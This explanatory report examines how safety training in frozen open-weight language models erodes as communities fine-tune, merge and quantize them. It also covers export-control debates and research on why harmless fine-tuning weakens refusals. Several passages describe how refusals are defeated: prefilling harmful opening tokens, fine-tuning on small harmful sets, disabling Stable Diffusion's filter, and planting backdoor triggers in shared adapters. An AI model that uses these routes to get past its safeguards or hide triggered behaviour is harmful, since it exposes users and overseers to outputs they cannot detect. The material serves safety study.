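# How safety training holds up when old open-weight models are kept in use by community editing

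## What does it mean to keep a frozen model in use by editing it?

A large language model is a neural network, and training it produces a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one node of the network acts on another, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and change it. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

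If developers stopped publishing new open-weight models, the existing ones would become frozen models, which their developers neither update nor replace with a newer open release. People would probably keep using them for years. To get current facts, more languages and new skills, they would have to alter or add to the files they already had. Those files also hold the results of the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The following sections cover what happens to that training after many changes by people who had no part in it.

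### Pretraining and safety training

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card lists about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1.46 million hours of processor time for a model of 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and will continue almost any text, but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

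Post-training does that by showing the base model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then adjusting it towards the answers that people prefer. The developer may make this adjustment by rewarding good outputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that providers typically use RLHF and DPO before release to make models refuse harmful requests. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse such requests and behave acceptably.

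Safety training can be a small part of a model's training after pretraining. OLMo 3 is a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training recipe as well as its weights. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the OLMo 3 mix, which has 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

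Post-training has a large effect on safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the OLMo 3 base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the finished Instruct model 3.9%. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the rate to 3.0%, the DPO stage raised it again, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of that increase. Later training can therefore change a model's safety even when the original developer does it with the original data.

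Pretraining and safety training both shape the same weights, so a maintainer has no separate safety component to leave untouched while editing the rest of the model.

### Why a released model goes out of date

Using a model does not change its weights, so a file from 2024 will perform the same computation in 2034. Meta describes Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data end in December 2023, as "a static model trained on an offline dataset". If a user asks the model in December 2026 about the past three years, its only information about that period is what the user includes in the question.

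Users' needs also change. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1 and allows others to fine-tune it for more if they take responsibility for doing so safely, which leaves part of the safety work to people outside the company.

Attackers also find new ways around safety training over time. Users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A new trick of this kind keeps working on every copy of the weights it was found on. A company that serves a model from its own computers can change or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively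 flattering and encouraging of self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Meta said it planned to put safety improvements for Llama 3.1 into future versions of the tuned models, which a model that stays frozen would not receive.

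### How third parties change a model

The most direct method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, such as court judgments, medical notes or conversations in Swahili. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts safety training itself as fine-tuning, and technically it is. The same procedure that taught a model to refuse can also weaken its refusals, sometimes even when the new examples are entirely harmless.

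Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory, and for that reason many people train a LoRA adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. A layer of the network stores its weights in a rectangular table, or matrix, W0, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces W0 with

W = W0 + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. The product BA has the same shape as W0, so the two can be added, but only B and A are trained. B starts at zero, and the model therefore behaves exactly as before when training begins.

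In gpt-oss-120b, the matrix that computes "queries" in each attention layer has 4,096 rows and 2,880 columns, or 11,796,480 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 65,536 entries and A has 46,080, which leaves 111,616 numbers to train, just under 1% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in the much larger GPT-3, which cut the file stored for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

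An adapter can stay in its own file, which leaves the original weights untouched and lets the user remove it at any time. Maintainers can also add the adapter's product BA to the original weights W0 and save the result as an ordinary model, so the adapter adds no extra computation when the model runs. To undo this, a user needs either A and B, so that they can subtract BA, or a copy of the original model.

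Merging combines several models that share an architecture. It needs no training data, and people use it to get, say, a coding model and a German model in one file. The basic form, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, is the plain average: if a given weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4. A variant called task arithmetic works with differences from the common ancestor. In the notation of *M-Loss* (2026), with n fine-tuned models θ1 to θn and an ancestor θ0,

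merged model = θ0 + (λ/n) × [(θ1 − θ0) + … + (θn − θ0)]

and the maintainer picks λ to make the learned differences count for more or less. At λ = 1 this is the plain average again. Merging produces a new set of weights, and the new model has two or more parents.

Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each can be stored in fewer bits, which lets the model fit on cheaper hardware. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares community formats that go down to a nominal 3 bits per weight with a 16-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which takes up about 15 GiB. Developers sometimes quantize too. OpenAI ran the post-training of gpt-oss with most of the weights already at 4.25 bits, so its safety training took the rounding into account, whereas a volunteer who quantizes a finished 16-bit model rounds the weights after safety training is over.

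Knowledge editing aims to change single facts. Suppose a country has elected a new president and the model still gives the old name. Instead of training the model on many examples, the editor calculates a change to a few weights that should make it give the new name, and writes that change into the file. The edit is meant to leave the rest of the model as it was, but experiments are needed to check this.

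Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. When the user asks a question, a separate program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering. The model can then take the new president's name from yesterday's newspaper, and the system stays current as long as someone updates the collection. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browsing tool so that it could reach information from after its June 2024 cutoff. Retrieval suits facts better than skills, because a model can get the winner of an election from a document but won't become fluent that way in a language it handles poorly.

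A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights, and its lineage is the chain of parents leading back to the original release. Not all derivatives are attempts at upkeep. The public fine-tunes that *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines include coding and function-calling models, but also some whose makers trained them on harmful data or deliberately removed the refusals. Deliberate removal matters here mainly as a comparison. It is harder to predict what happens to refusals when a maintainer wants a better German summarizer and has no views on refusals.

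### Chains and stars

M0 is the model as its developer released it, with its safety training intact, and Mk is the model after k edits. An edit is any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, merging, quantizing, or rewriting a fact. Adding retrieval doesn't count as an edit because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The edits can relate to each other in two ways. In a chain, each starts from the result of the one before. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, built chains of this sort by training a LoRA adapter on one task, adding it into the weights, training the next adapter on the combined model, and so on:

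Mk = M0 + Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δk

where Δ1 is the change made by the first edit, Δ2 by the second. The formula looks like simple addition, but the order matters. The third adapter was fitted to M2, and there is no guarantee that it would do the same job on M0.

In a star, every group edits M0 directly. One group makes M0 + Δa for legal work and another makes M0 + Δb for Welsh, and neither model includes the other's edit. Each derivative is therefore only one edit away from the developer's safety training, however many derivatives there are.

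A team that updates a model every year has to choose between a chain and a star. To build a chain, it fine-tunes last year's version on this year's material, which takes little compute. To build a star, it returns to M0 each year and trains on everything gathered since the release. This keeps k at 1, but the team must store all the old material, and the single edit grows larger every year. Communities do some of both. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps model families on Hugging Face, many of which are closer to stars, though some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. A test of one round of fine-tuning applies to any star whose edits resemble the one tested, but only to the first link of a chain.

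### What counts as safe

Four properties are at stake. A model should refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, tell the truth, and contain no hidden behaviour.

Researchers measure the first with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests, such as one for a working phishing email, that the model fulfils. A lower ASR means a safer model. If M0 fulfils one of ten such requests, its ASR is 10%. If M1 fulfils three of the same ten, its ASR is 30%, a rise of 20 percentage points.

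The over-refusal rate measures the second property. It is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Both this rate and the ASR are needed to judge a model, because one that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0% but is useless, with an over-refusal rate of 100%.

Real tests are larger and depend on a judge. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a second language model decided whether each answer was harmful. For over-refusal they used 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and 250 from XSTest. Different prompts or a different judge would give different percentages, so the percentages are most useful for comparing M0 and Mk on the same test. The HarmBench "attacks" were direct requests that made no attempt to trick the model, so a determined user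 may get more harmful answers from a model than its ASR suggests.

Truthfulness needs its own tests. Language models sometimes make false statements, known as hallucinations, with no outward sign of error. A frozen model also gives some answers that were correct at release but no longer are, and edits meant to fix them can introduce new errors.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest of the four to check. Li and colleagues describe models that act normally until the input meets some condition, such as containing a particular phrase or topic, and then produce an output that an attacker chose in advance. Someone can plant such a trigger by poisoning training data, changing weights directly, or including it in an adapter offered for download. Casper and colleagues argue that the risk is greater when many people have modified a model, since any one of them can introduce the trigger and it becomes hard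 to tell who did. ASR and over-refusal are little help in finding it, because the model can score as well as M0 on both if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

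## Could open releases stop, and who would look after the models that remain?

Developers were still publishing open-weight models in the autumn of 2026, but a complete stop is plausible. That year, the Chinese government drafted export controls that cover large language models, several companies kept new models closed, and others attached tighter licences to the weights they published. China matters most because its companies produced the largest and best open-weight models of 2026, with rare exceptions, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an industry analysis from early September.

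### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited items include technology for generating malicious code and the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

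China's revised export controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper, according to the commerce ministry's explanation in the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). A company that wants to open-source AI technology would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as it files. The ministry also says that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but letting the customer use it through a website, an app or an API (which lets one program send requests to another) would not.

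These terms do not affect the DeepSeek and Qwen weights that people outside China have already downloaded. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to ifeng's question-and-answer text, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

Future releases are at risk because a licence that is automatic now could become discretionary later, and the filing step gives officials a chance to refuse. Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but has made clear that it can. The risk also depends on how broadly officials interpret the prohibited items. Any model that programs well can write some malicious code, so a broad interpretation could cover general-purpose models that nobody built for attacks. The ministry says most of the listed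 technologies have specific technical thresholds, which would narrow the interpretation if the thresholds are high.

Chinese officials had considered going further. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and security. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely, but thought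 that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. Two of the AI items in the October draft, malicious code and vulnerability discovery, are consistent with his view.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register before transferring any listed technology, a requirement that lasts until there are final rules, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The interim system did not block everyone. Six days after it began, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available for download that week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

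### Why companies close models without being told to

Earlier in 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to a shortage of money. Chinese developers have raised far less than American ones, the state has put little into open models, and open releases won't pay for the data centres the next generation of models needs.

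Neither company stopped publishing weights. Alibaba later released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than K2 had. RedMonk, which lists these changes, was then tracking 96 models from all countries and counted 51% of them as open in some form.

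A stricter licence can matter a great deal to a maintainer. It may let a hospital download the weights and adapt them for its own staff, but require a small company to get permission before selling the adapted version to other hospitals. It is uncertain how far such terms are binding, because the law has not settled whether copyright applies to model weights.

Meta has come closest to stopping. Its Llama models did much to establish open weights, but in spring 2026 it launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. In August it promised the weights of a smaller version, Muse Glimmer, but it had not published them when RedMonk wrote in early September. At that point Llama's users had no newer open model from Meta to move to, although other companies were releasing new ones every few weeks.

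Commercial incentives suggest that some companies would stop open releases while others continued. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that very few companies have a financial reason to give away models that cost so much to train, and expects the field to shrink to a few developers. The main exception it gives is Nvidia, because people who run open models buy Nvidia's processors. RedMonk adds IBM, which sells consulting and software around its Granite models. IBM keeps these models to 30 billion parameters or fewer because customers want to run them on their own machines. If the companies with weaker incentives dropped out, modest new models would probably still be released, but the largest open models would have no open successor.

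### Who is defending open releases

The American government has considered restrictions of its own. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week White House officials had floated sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and let more people find and fix a model's weaknesses. RedMonk says 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed by the end of the following week. In mid-October, Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that face export restrictions.

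Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he argues that someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

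A testing rule of this kind could still end some open releases. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, its developer can add filters and monitor its use. Those measures don't apply to downloaded copies, so the same test result could allow a closed release but rule out an open one. Only the most capable models would be affected, because the industry proposals that Amodei welcomes would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

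### What a stop would leave behind

Both sides agree that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The signatories of the Nvidia letter also accept that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, and Amodei writes that nobody can withdraw released weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same fact and looks for other points at which controls could work. A ban could stop law-abiding companies from using a model, and a hosting site could delete its copy, but copies that people had already downloaded would still run.

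People would also have good reasons to keep running the models that remain. RedMonk judges that the open models of summer 2026 had passed the level closed models reached in November 2025, when they became widely useful for programming. It cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of business usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. Companies that have built products on these models would not drop them just because no new version came out.

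Outsiders' ability to look after a model depends heavily on its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes eighteen 80 GB graphics processors. Running the model takes more memory than that, and so does fine-tuning it. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits and fits on a good gaming card. Cloud companies, large firms and perhaps some governments could maintain models as large as Kimi K3. Hobbyists, university groups and small businesses would mostly work on models closer to Qwen's size, as many of them already do.

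### The people who edit models now

Laufer and colleagues conducted the widest survey of community-edited models, collecting the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. Uploaders can state which model theirs came from and whether they made it by fine-tuning, quantizing, merging or adding an adapter. The researchers joined these statements into family trees. A derivative whose uploader left the field blank appears in the trees as a model with no parent.

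One of the smaller trees begins with IBM's Granite 3.1. It contains 147 models over five generations, including the original. Eighteen models come directly from the original, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. The quantized versions and three of the fine-tunes have no derivatives of their own. The other 128 models all descend from the remaining two fine-tunes.

That is seven in eight of the derivatives. If one of those two fine-tunes had weakened the model's refusals, everyone further down its branch would have started from the weakened version, probably without knowing it. Laufer and colleagues say that outside developers contributed many of the 146, so some may be IBM's own. This matters for counting edits because developers often publish a base model and then their own assistant version of it, which the records list like any other fine-tune.

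Across the whole site, most fine-tuned models are close to their origin. The researchers found 191,072 links from a parent to a model fine-tuned from it. In 40,922 cases (about 21%), the parent was itself fine-tuned from another model, and in 10,965 (about 6%), the chain goes back at least one fine-tune further. Some of the first fine-tunes will again be the developer's own. Long chains are a minority today, but people have had newly released models to start from every few months. If those releases stopped, a volunteer who wanted an up-to-date model might well prefer someone else's recent derivative to an original several years old, and chains would then lengthen.

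The growth of the families is a hint about how long interest in a model lasts. Laufer and colleagues plotted the ten largest over time and found S-shaped curves, in which derivatives appear slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They did not test why growth levels off. One likely reason is that people move on to a newer release, in which case the curves are a poor guide to what would happen if new releases stopped. The curves also count new uploads rather than use, and a company can run the same derivative for years without publishing anything.

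Documentation gets thinner from one generation of models to the next. A model card is the page where a maker describes a model's training, purpose and limits. About 67% of all the models had one, and the median card was 238 words long. Models that belong to a family nearly always have a card, but a parent's is on average about twice as long as its child's. In about 30% of derivatives, the card includes a phrase like "automatically generated", which the researchers trace to the software used for fine-tuning and adapters. Such a card can record the training settings correctly but omit what was in the data or whether anyone tested the result. A maintainer who picks up a fourth-generation model has to piece together its history from several short cards by different people, some of whom may have lost interest years ago.

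Licences also change between parent and child models. They differed in 15% of the 320,065 pairs in which both models stated one, and the changes were mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence forbids some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the terms on. When a Gemma derivative carries a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these rules. Laufer and colleagues say this may breach the original terms, and suggest that the preference for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Someone using a model three generations after the original may never learn that the original developer prohibited some uses.

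Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, and English dominates among those they keep or add. More than 75% of the models that name any language include English, while Chinese, the next most common, appears in 4.4%. Volunteers work on what they or their customers need, so some of the languages the original supported may have no one to maintain them.

All of these findings come from labels and descriptions, which show who builds on whom and how much people write down. The researchers did not run the models, so we can't tell from these records which derivatives still refuse harmful requests.

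### Stable Diffusion 1.5

People have already spent years adapting Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model that the company Runway published in October 2022. It is small enough to run on a home computer with a gaming card, and people kept adapting it long after more capable open image models had appeared. Version 2.0 came out a month after 1.5, but Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion series, had removed most sexual images from its training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5.

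The model's main safeguard was a separate program that compared each finished picture with a fixed list of concepts and replaced it with a black image if the match was too close. Rando, Paleka and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), worked out what was on the list and found that it covered sexual content but ignored violence and gore. Anyone running the model at home could switch the filter off by changing one setting, without retraining, and makers of other interfaces could leave it out.

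A language model's refusals can't be switched off the way Stable Diffusion's filter could. But fine-tuning can weaken them, and the person doing it may not notice, whereas Stable Diffusion users knew whether the filter was on.

Much of what people made from Stable Diffusion is harmless, such as versions that draw in the style of watercolours or Japanese animation, but some of it is not. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for versions built to depict particular real people. They found almost 35,000, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total since November 2022. Of these versions, 96% targeted women, and many had descriptions suggesting they were for making sexual images without consent. The count covers the whole Stable Diffusion series and a newer family called Flux, so version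 1.5 accounts for only part of it. Many of the versions were LoRA adapters, which a person could train in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page without a public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until their owners changed the address. Volunteers uploaded a copy under a new name, with a note that they had no connection to Runway, and people went on downloading it.

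## Why does harmless fine-tuning weaken safety training?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. Researchers have known this since 2023 and have proposed several explanations, but each accounts for only part of the evidence.

### The 2023 finding and later tests

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. After one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. With Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly weakened safety slightly less.

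Qi and colleagues had trained Llama-2 with the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, and smaller batches generally weakened its safety further. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than other harmful requests. For comparison, training on just 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered to 80%. The researchers suggested that harmless data might make the model forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might work against refusing.

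Later experiments used newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on 100 Alpaca examples can remove most refusals. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) trained LoRA adapters on medical questions from MedQA and general instructions from OpenOrca. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 random examples from Dolly.

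| Study | Model | Harmless training data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |
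| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MedQA, LoRA | about 7% | 33–38% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenOrca, LoRA | about 7% | 34.5–39.5% |
| Bach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3,000 Dolly examples | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3,000 Dolly examples | 2.1% | 12.7% |

The attack success rates (ASRs) are best compared within a study, not between studies. Asif and Amiri's ranges cover three sets of requests, and their starting figure comes from a separate measurement in the same paper.

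The 75.4% figure needs some care because training all the weights on 100 examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples the score fell to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A volunteer would probably notice the damage and discard the model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying because the model still scored 65.3% on MMLU. It would have seemed fine in ordinary use while fulfilling almost half of the harmful requests. Qwen barely changed under the same treatment, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

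The subject of the fine-tuning data seems to matter little. Asif and Amiri found almost the same attack success rates after fine-tuning on medical questions, general instructions and school mathematics problems.

### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "I cannot" will nearly always continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes those first few tokens and has little effect on what the model would write later in the answer.

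They tested this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. When they forced every answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. They then compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models gave to each possible next token at every position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. When they started a safety-trained model's answer with the opening tokens of a harmful one, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

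If refusal depends on so few tokens, fine-tuning can weaken it by changing very little. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the largest changes in the first tokens of its responses. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They did not measure token-by-token changes with harmless data, but the same reasoning could apply. Nearly every example in a dataset like Alpaca starts by answering the question, so training on it should make the model more likely to start that way even when the request is harmful.

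Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that the opening words are only part of the explanation. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, using 256 refusal examples for one version and about 10,000 for another. Both versions then had an attack success rate of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 85.7% for the first version and 59.6% for the second. Forcing the answers to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rates to 34.9% and 2.1%. The first version still fulfilled about a third of the harmful requests even when its answers began with a refusal, so fine-tuning had changed more than the opening words.

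The depth of safety training also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, the staged version suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that safety training uses far less data than pretraining. They argue that a model behaves a bit like a spring, a property they call elasticity. Safety training stretches it away from its pretrained behaviour, and later fine-tuning lets it pull back.

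Their argument treats the model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, because predictable words need less space. But its capacity is limited, and everything it has learned competes for it. Let D1 be the pretraining data, D2 the safety data and D3 the new fine-tuning data, and let γ1 and γ2 measure how badly the model compresses D1 and D2. As D3 grows, both get worse, at rates related by

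dγ2/dl = Θ(k × dγ1/dl)

where k = |D1| / |D2| and l = |D3| / |D2|. The bars mean the size of a dataset, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The result is for a large k and a small l, which is to say a great deal of pretraining data and only a little new data. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model would get worse at the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast.

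Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and safety training to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiff spring (pretraining) stretches little while the soft one (safety training) stretches a lot. In their experiments, models lost the trained behaviour quickly at first and then more slowly as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. If that holds generally, the most capable frozen models would be among the easiest to damage.

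Bach and colleagues found some support for the idea. They measured how far fine-tuned models were from the pretrained and safety-trained versions. The harmless examples that weakened refusals the most also left the models closest to the pretrained version.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas a maintainer trains on the new data after the other training is over. It also accounts only for the amount of data, so it doesn't explain why one set of harmless examples can do much more damage than another of the same size.

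### Overlapping gradients

Another explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier because new training changes the same weights. This can be shown with gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much the model's error (its loss) would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

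Suppose a model has only two weights. On examples of refusals, its gradient is g_safe = (0, 2), so increasing the second weight makes it worse at refusing. On a maintainer's medical examples, the gradient is g_task = (3, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step is

−0.1 × (3, −1) = (−0.3, +0.1)

This lowers the medical loss by about 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.0. But it also raises the second weight by 0.1, which increases the safety loss by about 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The model therefore gets worse at refusing, even though the medical examples contain nothing about refusing.

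The maintainer could avoid this by removing the part of the step that affects safety. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, use a formula for this from an existing method called A-GEM. It applies when the two gradients conflict, meaning that g_task · g_safe is negative:

g_new = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) × g_safe

In the example, g_task · g_safe = 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, and ‖g_safe‖² = 4, so g_new = (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The new step is (−0.3, 0), which doesn't change the safety loss and lowers the medical loss by 0.9 instead of 1.0. These figures are accurate only for small steps. If the safety loss curves sharply, a big step can raise it even after this correction.

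Alssum and colleagues tested several methods designed to prevent forgetting, on three tasks and three model families. The methods kept the attack success rate lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, which suggests that forgetting is at least part of the cause.

Overlap seems to make the damage worse without being necessary for it. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training examples. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random examples raised its attack success rate to 76.2%. Fine-tuning on the 100 with the least resemblance still raised it to 52.7%, or to 66.7% when a second ranking method was used. The lowest-ranked examples may still have had some overlap.

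Refusals also come back too easily for the model to have forgotten them completely. After the model was trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0%. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, though this result doesn't settle whether maintainers can rely on such repairs.

### A refusal direction and safety layers

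Several experiments suggest that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt. After fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals, the activations still largely separated harmful from harmless prompts. The activations of base models with no safety training separated them almost as well, so this ability seems to come from pretraining. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations can also show when a model is writing something harmful, and that this signal gets clearer as the answer goes on, even though the model doesn't stop.

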